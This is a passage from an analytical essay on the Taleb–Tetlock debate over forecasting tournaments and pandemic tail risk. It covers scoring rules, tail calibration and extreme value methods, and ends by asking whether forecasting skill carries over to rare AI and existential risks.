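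That is a good answer about the shape of the tail, but the missing outbreaks also affect the estimate of how likely a new outbreak is to become large. About 25 of the 72 outbreaks, or 35%, were big enough to be used in the fit. If 2,500 outbreaks had passed 1,000 deaths and the same 25 grew that big, the share would be 1%. A government facing a new virus needs to know this probability as well as the shape of the tail.

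Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo attack tournaments almost in passing in the same paper. They refer to the "superforecasting" masquerade and write in a footnote that using "sports-like" tournaments to build survival functions for extreme risks "is simply wrong and violates elementary probability theory". A survival function gives the probability of exceeding each possible threshold.

This is inaccurate as a description of the IARPA tournaments. The organisers chose events with middling odds and were not trying to trace such curves. Taleb would have had a stronger case against people who cite tournament results as if they showed skill at judging catastrophes.

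### What the tournaments were for

Tetlock and colleagues read "masquerade" as close to an accusation of fraud. They answer that IARPA scored the forecasts impartially and archived the data for the public, and that the project led to more than 20 peer-reviewed papers. This supports the honesty of the results but has no bearing on whether they are informative about tail risks.

The tournament researchers' more relevant answer is that estimating tails "never was the goal" of tournaments that aimed to improve analysts' short-term forecasts. They compare dismissing this work to dismissing a 30% improvement in human eyesight because people still can't spot predators miles away.

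This reply describes the project's aims fairly. But if the tournaments did not measure judgment about extreme risks, the superforecasters' scores are not evidence of such judgment.

In a footnote, Tetlock and colleagues ask why Taleb should find Brier scores convincing when experts fail but not when superforecasters succeed. Taleb's 2007 book, *The Black Swan*, praised Tetlock's 2005 study of experts, which also used Brier scores. Part of the answer is that experts who struggle with ordinary political questions are unlikely to do better on rare events, while people who do well on ordinary questions may still struggle with rare events. This justifies doubt about superforecasters' judgment of rare events, but not about their results on the questions they answered.

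### Hits and false alarms

The reply's main argument uses signal detection theory, a standard way of studying how well people tell signal from noise. Suppose an analyst has to decide, for each of many possible threats, whether to sound an alarm. The hit rate is the share of real threats that get an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that get one. Any analyst can raise their hit rate by sounding the alarm more readily, but this also raises their false-alarm rate. A more skilled analyst has a lower false-alarm rate at the same hit rate.

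In the usual model, each case gives the analyst an impression of danger, which we can treat as a number. For harmless cases the number follows a standard bell curve centred on 0. For real threats it follows the same curve centred on d′ ("d-prime"), so a larger d′ means greater skill at telling threats from harmless cases. The analyst sounds the alarm whenever the number exceeds a cutoff c. Then

hit rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′) and false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

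where Φ has the same meaning as before. To catch half of the real threats, the analyst sets c equal to d′, which makes the false-alarm rate 1 − Φ(d′). Tetlock and colleagues assume a d′ of 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for regular forecasters, and call both values rough approximations. At a 50% hit rate, greater skill therefore cuts the false-alarm rate from 31% to 16%.

In this model, accuracy, measured by d′, is separate from caution, which depends on the cutoff c. The tournament researchers try to raise d′, while Taleb urges governments to lower c when whole societies are at risk. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the two programmes complement each other, and that choosing the cutoff is a value judgment for policymakers.

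Their curves describe questions on which the event has a 10% to 90% chance. If 30% of the events happen and each group predicts half of those, 57% of the superforecasters' alarms are true, compared with 41% of the regular forecasters'. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, a smaller share of alarms is true when threats are rarer. The next table applies the rates from the 2022 reply to 10,000 possible threats, of which 100 are real.

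| Real threats caught | False alarms: superforecasters | False alarms: regular forecasters | True alarms: superforecasters | True alarms: regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 1,584 | 3,069 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 84 of 100 | 4,950 | 6,633 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 99 of 100 | 8,910 | 9,504 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Even in the top row, about 97 of every 100 superforecaster alarms are false. Whether such an alarm is still useful depends on how the cost of responding compares with the loss. If a response prevents the whole loss, responding to a superforecaster's alarm pays on average when the loss is more than 33 times the cost of the response. For a regular forecaster's alarm, the threshold is 62 times. The extra skill therefore changes the decision when the loss is 50 times the cost, because responding pays on average only if the alarm comes from a superforecaster.

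But suppose the loss is 200 times the cost of the precaution. Superforecasters miss half of the real threats in the top row, so a case they don't flag still has a 0.6% chance of being real. With that chance, a precaution is worth taking if the loss is more than about 167 times its cost, so the government should take it whether or not they flag a threat. Taleb has this situation in mind, where the precaution costs little and the possible loss is enormous. The table also shows that skill matters less as policy becomes more cautious. A government that insists on catching 99% of threats will face nearly as many false alarms from superforecasters as from everyone else.

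All of these figures depend on superforecasters keeping their advantage when events are rare. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero for increasingly rare events. They admit that no one had tested whether selection and training produce teams that can cope with tail risks. (Tetlock was then starting a tournament on existential risk to test this.) If d′ were zero for events with a 1% chance, only 1% of alarms would be true, which is no better than picking cases at random. The signal-detection argument therefore explains how skill would help with rare threats, but it isn't evidence that anyone has that skill.

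### Does precaution need probabilities?

Taleb's alternative to forecasting extreme risks is a version of the precautionary principle. For dangers that multiply and threaten a whole system, Taleb and colleagues ask for "evidence of no harm" before people take the risk, where scientists would ordinarily ask for evidence of harm. They argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, just as a passenger who is unsure about the pilot's skill should get off the plane before takeoff. They also reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin. Someone who plays Russian roulette for money can't average the winnings over many rounds, because the game ends at the first loss.

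They accept that some risk claims are "frivolous", so they limit the rule to systemic risks from fat-tailed processes that multiply. Tetlock and colleagues see this concession as decisive. They argue that people can't separate frivolous claims from serious ones without judging how likely each story is, and that otherwise anyone could block a new technology by inventing a worst case. Their examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

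Ioannidis and colleagues similarly object that there is no single worst case to prepare for, so a government still has to choose between preparing for events with a 0.1% chance and events with a 0.001% chance. They add that Taleb's reasoning would require Greece to evacuate the volcanic island of Santorini.

The rule doesn't apply to the Santorini example, because an eruption on one island doesn't set off eruptions elsewhere. Taleb and colleagues can often screen out a risk by checking whether one event causes more, without estimating any probabilities. They can exclude car accidents, for instance, because one accident rarely causes another, whereas each infection can lead to several more.

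The collider is a better counterexample. Some people feared that it would start a runaway process that could destroy the Earth, which is the kind of danger the rule covers. Physicists dismissed the fear because they judged such a process extraordinarily unlikely. New viruses raise the same problem more often. Any virus that passes between people can multiply, but few cause pandemics, so a government that can't take strict measures against all of them has to decide which are more likely to spread. Tetlock and colleagues are therefore right that precaution depends on probabilities, even when nobody states them.

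Those probabilities can be quite rough, though. A measure that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 1% or 3%. Taleb and colleagues favour relatively cheap measures: quarantines for travellers, limits on events where one person can infect many others, and face masks. They describe lockdowns as the result of failing to take such steps early.

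Ioannidis and colleagues are mostly concerned with long lockdowns, which they compare to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They think anyone who plans for extreme death tolls from Covid-19 should also consider extreme harms from the response, such as a projected 1.4 million additional tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025. If the response could do that much harm, a government has much more reason to want an accurate estimate of the danger.

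The two camps agree more about the early weeks of an outbreak. Ioannidis and colleagues accept immediate "better-safe-than-sorry" measures while little is known, but in the journal version of their paper they argue that reasoning from fat tails becomes less useful as data accumulate. Taleb and colleagues disagree, writing that new data may change the expected scale of the pandemic but not the shape of the tail, and that a disease people stop taking seriously is likely to "run wild".

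### The 2023 rejoinder

Taleb and colleagues begin their rejoinder by declining to answer most of Tetlock's points, saying that two earlier papers had covered them. They repeat that managing a pandemic requires knowing the whole distribution of outcomes, especially its tail, and insist that "warning is not predicting". They also reject the language of false positives, which they think suits medicine but not insurance.

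Their objection is partly valid against the simple model above, which counts an outbreak that kills 10,000 people and one that kills 10 million as one hit each. An analyst could give larger outbreaks more weight, but would then need to know the tail expectation. Still, even with a distribution, a government has to decide when to close an airport or release a stockpile of vaccines, and any rule it uses will produce some false alarms.

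In their rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues also ask for proof that better probabilities help anyone. They ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% makes a difference in any practical situation.

Tetlock and colleagues had offered a more dramatic example, in which a US president raises the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in autumn 2019. They suggest that a prudent president would have acted differently at 10%, and would have been more likely to believe briefers with good track records.

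Suppose a stockpile of medical equipment costs $5 billion and would prevent $100 billion of losses in a pandemic. It is worth buying if the chance of a pandemic is above 5%. Raising the estimated chance from 1% to 10% would therefore change the decision, but raising it from 15% to 17% would not. The smaller change would matter only if the stockpile cost between 15% and 17% of the losses it would prevent.

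Some decisions are a matter of degree, however. An insurer who will owe a fixed sum if a conflict breaks out should charge about 13% more if the probability of conflict is 17% than if it is 15%. Taleb and colleagues are probably right that many small refinements to a forecast change nothing, but they go too far in saying they see no practical benefit.

Tetlock's example has a different weakness. He assumes the improvement that the example is supposed to justify, since nothing in the reply shows that people trained in tournaments would have reached 10% in the autumn of 2019.

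The reply's claim about early warnings has a similar gap. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasts of small naval clashes could help warn of a war between China and the United States, which they say could kill 600 million people. Using the forecasts this way requires some estimate of how clashes and wars are connected.

Suppose that the chance of such a war in a given year is 1 in 1,000, that a deadly clash comes before 80% of wars, and that clashes also happen in 20% of years without a war. A clash then raises the chance of war to 0.4%, and a year without a clash lowers it to 0.025%. If forecasters move the chance of a clash from 15% to 17%, the chance of war rises by 0.0075 percentage points. If the war would kill 600 million people, that rise still amounts to 45,000 expected deaths. But this result depends on invented inputs, and there have been too few wars between great powers for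 anyone to check them. The reply doesn't show that near-term questions provide useful warnings, though they may well do so.

The two sides also challenged each other about money. Taleb is affiliated with Universa Investments, a firm that sells protection against market crashes, and Tetlock and colleagues called on him to be more open about the returns from such strategies. Taleb and colleagues answered that qualified investors could already see the audited returns, and that one fund's record can't settle a mathematical question. They then asked of the superforecasters, "why aren't they so rich?" By their own reasoning, the superforecasters' wealth wouldn't settle the question either. A forecast about a foreign government can be useful to a public agency even if there is no market in which to trade on it.

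### The superforecasters' own pandemic forecast

On 20 February 2020, Tetlock's superforecasters gave a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 Covid-19 cases a month later, as Alexander (2020) recounts in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. According to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, they saw no reason to change that estimate two weeks later. Good Judgment Open (2020) asked the public a version of the question and closed it on 19 March with the answer "More than 200,000".

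A 3% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.94 and a log score of 3.5. One such miss is weak evidence of the group's overall skill, but it somewhat weakens the claim about early warnings, because the question was short-range and about a catastrophe that had already begun.

Alexander argues that the greater failure was ignoring small probabilities. Liptay, a forecaster, made a similar point to UnHerd, saying that a government should prepare for "the 95% outcome" and not for the 50% one. This advice is sensible, and a 3% chance of rapid global spread was enough to justify cheap precautions. But it weakens the case for greater accuracy, because a government that acts at 3% doesn't need its forecasters to say 30%. A correct "no" wouldn't have meant safety either, since a slower pandemic could have stayed below 200,000 cases until May and later killed millions.

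Taleb's rule gave better advice on this occasion. Taleb and Bar-Yam had argued for early prevention in January 2020, without predicting how many people would die. It is hard to say how well the rule works in general without knowing how often it would have called for the same measures against outbreaks that died out on their own. Taleb and colleagues don't give that number. It is a false-alarm rate, so Tetlock's framework is a useful way to test Taleb's rule.

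Asking forecasters for whole distributions did not solve the problem either. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the debate in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) and concluded that Taleb was right about point forecasts, but that "distributional forecasts are really hard". Later studies support this:

- Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, pandemic, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. They asked for ranges with a 75% chance of containing the true figures for the end of the year. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the public, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic.
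- *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. During the growth phases of three major waves, ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time contained it less than half the time.
- *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the models did worse than simply assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

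*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports another encouraging result for human forecasters. Volunteers gave full probability distributions for future case numbers, and their error score for forecasts two weeks ahead was 11% lower than that of a combination of models. Avoiding very large errors seemed important for a good average score. But only 32 people took part, typically with six forecasts for each target, and predicting cases two weeks ahead is very different from estimating the chance that a new virus will kill ten million people.

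### Which claims survive

Taleb is right that a tournament record does not establish skill at judging extreme risks, and Tetlock and colleagues largely concede this. The "masquerade" charge fails because the tournaments were never meant to measure tail risk. Tetlock and colleagues are right that any rule for precaution relies on some judgment of probability, although a very rough one is enough when the precaution is cheap.

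The tournament researchers' claim that the two programmes are complementary is logically sound, since a forecaster who could tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk would help a cautious government decide where to spend its money. But neither side had the data to determine whether superforecasters can do this.

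## What a score can show about rare events

A tournament could try to collect the missing data by asking about rare events. It would need to distinguish between forecasters who disagree about small probabilities, and the usual scores do this badly. This problem arises regardless of the size of the outcome, even when a decision depends only on the probability.

### One in a hundred or one in a thousand

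Suppose two forecasters assess a set of events that each have a true chance of 1%. One says 1% every time, and the other says 0.1%, understating the risk tenfold. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 per question. If the true chance were 50% and the forecasters said 50% and 60%, the gap would be 0.10² = 0.01, about 120 times as large.

In a tournament that mixes rare and ordinary events, errors about the rare ones hardly affect the ranking. A forecaster whose probabilities are ten times too low on 100 rare questions loses, on average, a total of 0.0081 points, which is less than the loss from being ten percentage points off on one ordinary question.

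Organisers could score the rare events separately, but this only helps if some of them happen. If none does, a forecaster who gave each event a 0.1% chance outscores one who correctly gave it 1%, because 0.1% is closer to zero. With 100 independent questions, each about an event with a 1% chance, the chance that none happens is 0.99^100, or 37%. It takes about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

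Under the Brier score, the accurate forecaster finishes ahead only if the share of events that happen exceeds 0.55%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. With 300 questions, that requires at least two events, and there is a 20% chance of fewer. The table gives the chance that the worse forecaster finishes ahead.

| Independent questions | Truth 50%, rival says 60% (Brier) | Truth 1%, rival says 0.1% (Brier) | Truth 1%, rival says 0.1% (log) |
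|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 7% | 1% |

The log score gives small probabilities much more weight, because it depends on the ratio between two forecasts and not on the difference. The rival's expected loss per question is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

where a nat is the unit of a score based on natural logarithms. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% costs 0.020 nats. The tenfold error about a rare event now costs about 70% as much as the ordinary error, compared with less than 1% under the Brier score.

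The drawback is that one outcome can decide a contest. When a rare event happens, the rival loses ln 10 = 2.3 nats to the accurate forecaster, which is the expected gain from correctly saying 50% instead of 60% on 113 ordinary questions. The outcome can also favour the wrong forecaster. If the true chance was 0.1%, as the rival said, there is still a 10% chance that at least one event happens in 100 questions, and the forecaster who said 1% then wins.

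Changing the score doesn't help when none of the events happens, because whoever gave the lower probability then does better under every strictly proper score. All these figures also depend on the questions being independent. A hundred questions about whether a new virus will overwhelm hospitals in a hundred countries would mostly resolve the same way, so they would provide far less evidence than a hundred questions about separate risks.

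### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why it is misleading to judge forecasters only on disasters that happened. A forecast of probability q then receives a penalty of (1 − q)², so the best forecast is always 100%. Someone who predicts a crash every year gets a perfect score, because the years without a crash are left out.

The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. An "extremist" also knew the predictable part but deliberately added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The table shows their results on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier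 score over every threshold. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the highest 5% of outcomes | All outcomes, but only thresholds above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. The last column includes every case and emphasises the tail in a different way, described below. By that measure, the extremist is last again.

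Lerch and colleagues found the same distortion in forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model that let its parameters change over time did best over the full set of quarters, but it did worse than a simpler model in the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation. In the high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed to forecast better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter. That makes no sense as a measure of skill, because the current-quarter forecasts used more information.

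The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict, since even an excellent forecaster will miss most extremes. It also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who expects scrutiny only after a catastrophe risks nothing by overstating its chance. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's study of the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, in which the economists who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

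This is also a reason to be cautious in judging the Covid-19 forecasts. The superforecasters' 3% looks bad and Taleb's early warning looks good partly because we know a pandemic followed.

### Scoring only the tail

The last column of the table uses a threshold-weighted CRPS. For a threshold t, it is

∫ (P_z − y_z)² dz, from t upward

where P_z is the forecast probability that the outcome exceeds z, and y_z is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. This amounts to scoring only the upper rungs of a ladder of yes-or-no questions. Quiet cases still count, so the extremist pays for predicting extremes that don't arrive.

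Weighting a score can reveal skill that doesn't show up in an ordinary average. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes a comparison of meteorologists with automated temperature forecasts. Mean squared error showed no significant difference, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at predicting extreme temperatures. This is encouraging for human judgment, although extreme temperatures are far more frequent than catastrophes.

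The weakness appears when the threshold is so high that few or no outcomes exceed it. The forecaster who put the least probability on the tail then gets the best score, as the one who said 0.1% did. Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 observations from a fat-tailed distribution, comparing a thin-tailed forecast with an equal blend of that forecast and the true distribution. The blend scores better on average under any proper score. Yet as they raised the threshold, statistical tests based on the weighted scores favoured the blend less and less often, and two of the three weighted scores increasingly favoured the thin-tailed forecast.

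They conclude that weighted scores usually have little advantage over ordinary ones in identifying the better forecaster. A weighted score makes clear which part of the distribution organisers are grading, but it can't make up for a lack of extreme events in the sample.

### What no score can certify

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a stronger limit, which holds however much data there is. Let A be the true distribution and B another distribution with a fatter tail. Now consider a forecaster who reports a blend of the two:

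M = (1 − λ)A + λB

where λ is a small positive number. Far enough out, almost all of the blend's probability comes from B, so M has the tail index of B however small λ is. But for any proper scoring rule, the expected penalty for reporting M instead of A is at most

C × λ/(1 − λ)

where C is the expected penalty for reporting A when B is true. C doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as λ does. For any margin someone cares to name, there is therefore a forecast with the wrong tail index whose expected score is within that margin of the best possible.

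For example, suppose that the death tolls of pandemics that kill more than a million people follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3. A forecaster reports a blend of 99.9% of that distribution and 0.1% of one with α = 1.16. The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, here deaths. The true distribution has an expected score of 300,000 deaths, and the blend's is worse by about a third of one death. Yet the blend has a tail index of 1.16 instead of 3, and it puts the chance of more than a billion deaths at over 300 times the true value.

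The theorem covers features that depend only on the far end of the distribution: the tail index, the related extreme value index, and the largest possible outcome. It applies to every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scoring rules together does not avoid this limitation.

Scores can still provide some information about the tail. A strictly proper score ranks the true distribution first on average, although its lead may be too small to detect. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles, such as the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded, are easier to score. Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond such a quantile, is also easier to score if the forecaster reports the quantile too. The chance of passing a fixed threshold can be scored as an ordinary binary forecast.

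The theorem also doesn't cover the tail expectation at a fixed threshold, because that expectation is an average. Squared error is a suitable score for an average when the variance is finite. In the pandemic example, the blend raises the expected toll by only 0.4%, from 1.5 million to about 1.506 million.

The theorem partly supports Taleb. A scored record can't show that a forecaster has the right shape for the tail. The theorem doesn't rule out scoring forecasts of expected losses, but doing so is hard in practice. If losses have a Pareto tail with α below 2, their variance is infinite and average squared errors never converge. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that even when a suitable score exists, realistic samples may be too small to distinguish competing forecasters.

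### Checking how often and how far

Allen and colleagues propose checking the calibration of the tail directly, with two tests that match Taleb's distinction between probability and size:

- **Occurrence.** Count the outcomes that passed a high threshold, and divide by the sum of the forecast probabilities of passing it. The ratio should be close to 1.
- **Severity.** Take only the outcomes that passed the threshold, and see where each one falls in the forecast distribution of outcomes beyond it. A tenth should land in the top tenth of that distribution, a tenth in the next tenth, and so on.

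Forecasters need to get both the probability of a large flood and the relative odds of a large flood and a very large one right. Someone who gives every large flood half its true probability can still have the right relative odds.

Allen and colleagues applied the tests to 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical methods for correcting a weather model's output, one using a bell-like logistic distribution and the other using a distribution from extreme value theory that allows a fatter tail. The logistic method had a CRPS about 1% better, but its tail was much too thin, so it gave unreliable forecasts of heavy rain and would have been the wrong choice for flood warnings. The other method was much better calibrated in the tail, although it did not pass every formal test at every threshold.

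These tests measure calibration and not discrimination, so a forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every day can pass both.

### Training a model for strong winds

If ordinary scores neglect the tail, developers could train forecasting models on something else. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried this with three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 stations. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%, as extreme. They trained three kinds of model, from a simple statistical formula to neural networks, on the CRPS, an ordinary score. All three were reasonably well calibrated overall, but not in the tail.

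In the simplest model, adding a penalty for poor tail calibration cut the measure of tail miscalibration by 65%, but made the measure of overall miscalibration 187% worse and the CRPS 4.8% worse. The 187% figure overstates the damage because overall miscalibration was very low to begin with. In absolute terms, tail calibration improved by more than overall calibration worsened.

Adding a threshold-weighted CRPS led to a smaller trade-off. In the simplest model, tail calibration improved by 45% and overall calibration worsened by 14%. In both kinds of neural network, tail calibration improved by 49% and overall calibration improved slightly, but CRPS was between 0.1% and 0.2% worse. The trade-off between parts of the distribution arises only because the models can't represent the true distribution exactly.

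Wessel and colleagues also trained each kind of neural network 100 times, changing only the randomness. Copies of the same kind had nearly identical CRPS and overall calibration, but in one kind, some copies were well calibrated for strong winds and others were badly miscalibrated. If human forecasters vary in the same way, two people with equal records on ordinary questions could differ greatly on extreme ones, and nobody could tell from their scores.

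### Counting hits and false alarms

Many warnings don't include a probability. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported 2,803 tornado predictions, over 96% of which were correct. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) recounts how critics replied that someone who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley still showed skill, because he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55%, and raised false alarms in only 2.6% of the cases without one.

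Ebert and Milne argue that the only adequate skill score for such forecasts is the Peirce score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley's was 0.52. But as events get rarer, both rates usually fall towards zero, and the difference between them falls too. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, propose a measure that avoids this:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

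where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Random alarms give H = F and an index of zero. If H is 10% and F is 1%, the index is 1/3. If H is 1% and F is 0.01%, it is still 1/3, while the Peirce score has dropped from 0.09 to 0.0099. The index depends on how quickly false alarms disappear compared with hits. Finley's comes to 0.72.

A symmetric version, SEDI, adds matching terms for misses and correct forecasts of no event. Researchers still use it. For example, *PARDIG* (2026) reports SEDI values above 0.55 for a system that estimates rainfall from satellite data, at intensities of up to 25 millimetres an hour.

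These indices keep scores from shrinking to uninformative values, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few events. Stephenson and three co-authors named both obstacles to judging forecasts of rare events in a 2008 paper on an earlier index, but they addressed only the first. With a single event, the hit rate must be 0 or 100%, so the EDI is −1 or 1 whatever the forecaster's skill.

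### Fitting the tail to past events

Extreme value theory, which Taleb and colleagues recommend for estimating tails, relies on a mathematical result that holds for most standard distributions. Beyond a high enough threshold t, the excess approximately follows a "generalized Pareto" distribution:

P(X > t + x, given X > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail is fat, with tail index α = 1/ξ. A statistician fits σ and ξ to all the outcomes above a moderately high threshold, then extends the curve to sizes nobody has seen. *A Probability Model for Verifying Deterministic Forecasts of Extreme Events* applies a similar idea to forecasts. It uses two parameters to describe how closely forecasts and observations agree at high levels, so meteorologists can estimate hit rates for events rarer than those in their data.

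Extending the curve magnifies any error in its shape. With a simple Pareto tail, the chance that an epidemic past the threshold reaches at least 100 times the threshold is 100^(−α). Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of α for pandemics ranges from 0.47 to 0.91, which puts that chance between 11% and 1.5%. A government could still conclude that the risk of a very large pandemic is not negligible. But for a new kind of danger, there may be no past events to fit a curve to.

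### What weather forecasters have

Weather forecasters can use all of these methods because they get many outcomes. The stations in the rainfall study reported every day, which produced over 80,000 scored forecasts in two years. Instruments recorded how much rain fell as well as whether it rained. The weather centre had also rerun its model for 20 years of past dates, and the developers could fit their corrections to the results.

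Even so, the studies cover events much less extreme than catastrophes. About 1 in 200 observations exceeded the highest rainfall threshold that Allen and colleagues used. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study wind speeds higher than their 1-in-40 threshold but lacked the data.

AI systems have never caused more than a million deaths in a year, so nobody can calculate a hit rate for forecasts of such an event, check forecasts of its severity or fit a tail to past data. If the true chance were 1% a year, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of at least one event. Asking separately about each country or developer would add few independent outcomes, since one catastrophe could affect them all. A forecast of human extinction could never be scored as correct, because nobody would survive to score it. AI systems also change from year to year, unlike the physics of storms.

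Organisers could instead ask about smaller harms, such as whether cyberattacks that rely on AI will cost more than $1 million, $10 million or $100 million. Enough of these might happen to show which forecasters judge moderately large losses well. Applying that record to a catastrophe assumes that the largest losses come from the same process as the smaller ones. This may be reasonable for larger cyberattacks, but it is much less reasonable for an AI system that escapes human control, which might not be a larger version of any incident in the data.

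## Whether accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to rare and distant ones

If nobody can score forecasts of catastrophes directly, the next best evidence would be that forecasters who do well on questions that resolve soon also show good judgment on questions that don't. In their reply to Taleb, Tetlock and colleagues conceded that no one had tested whether this holds for tail risks. Researchers have since looked for such a link in several ways, and the question matters more now that AI systems forecast as well as the best humans.

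### Scoring forecasts without outcomes

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept much of the criticism of forecasting tournaments and call the tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). A question about extinction by 2100 gives forecasters no feedback for decades, and a question that resolves next year may have little to do with extinction.

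Their main proposal is reciprocal scoring, which gives feedback without waiting for outcomes. Organisers randomly split highly accurate forecasters into two teams, then score each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast. If the teams can't collude, the best strategy should be to work out what careful people would conclude, which means studying the question properly. Earlier work by Karger and others found that forecasts made this way were often as accurate as those of people trying to predict the real outcome.

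That comparison was possible only because the outcomes became known. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams that share a misconception about a danger nobody has seen will correctly predict each other's mistaken forecasts and score well. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee truth. The method therefore depends on accuracy carrying over from ordinary questions to rare and distant ones, and it can't be used to show that this happens.

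They also propose "conditional trees", which link near-term events to distant ones. Their invented example starts with whether AI systems will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, then moves to whether world economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045, and ends with whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The chance of catastrophe ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on the earlier answers. A tree that started with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would be useless, because the answer wouldn't change any later forecast.

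To compare possible first questions, they use an evidence ratio:

evidence ratio = |average forecast after "yes" − average forecast after "no"| / average spread within the two branches

Suppose forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 13% on average after a "yes" and 1% after a "no", with standard deviations of 4 and 2 percentage points. The averages differ by 12 points and the mean standard deviation is 3, so the ratio is 4. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) But the ratio measures only what forecasters believe, so a question can get a high ratio because everyone believes in a connection that doesn't exist.

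Karger and colleagues recommend using log scores to grade forecasts of very unlikely events. They also suggest that forecasters practise in simulated worlds, where the correct probability can be known even when it is below 1%.

How far ahead anyone can see is a guess at this stage. Karger and colleagues assume that accuracy falls with time according to

long-run accuracy = short-run accuracy × d^√years

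and try values of 0.75 and 0.9 for d. After 25 years, forecasters would keep 24% of their short-run accuracy with the lower value and 59% with the higher one. Because they expect accuracy to fade, they put more hope in people who quickly update short-range forecasts than in long-range visionaries. A government can manage with good forecasts for the next few years if it can change course as news arrives. This works for dangers that give some warning.

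### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

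Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by a statistically insignificant 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

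Individual participants still failed to beat either of two very simple rules, forecasting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The participants may have known things about rare events that the rules ignored, but the scores from these 38 questions provide little evidence that they did.

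The largest surprises were in AI. Three questions were about scores on standard tests of language models, and a fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
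| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
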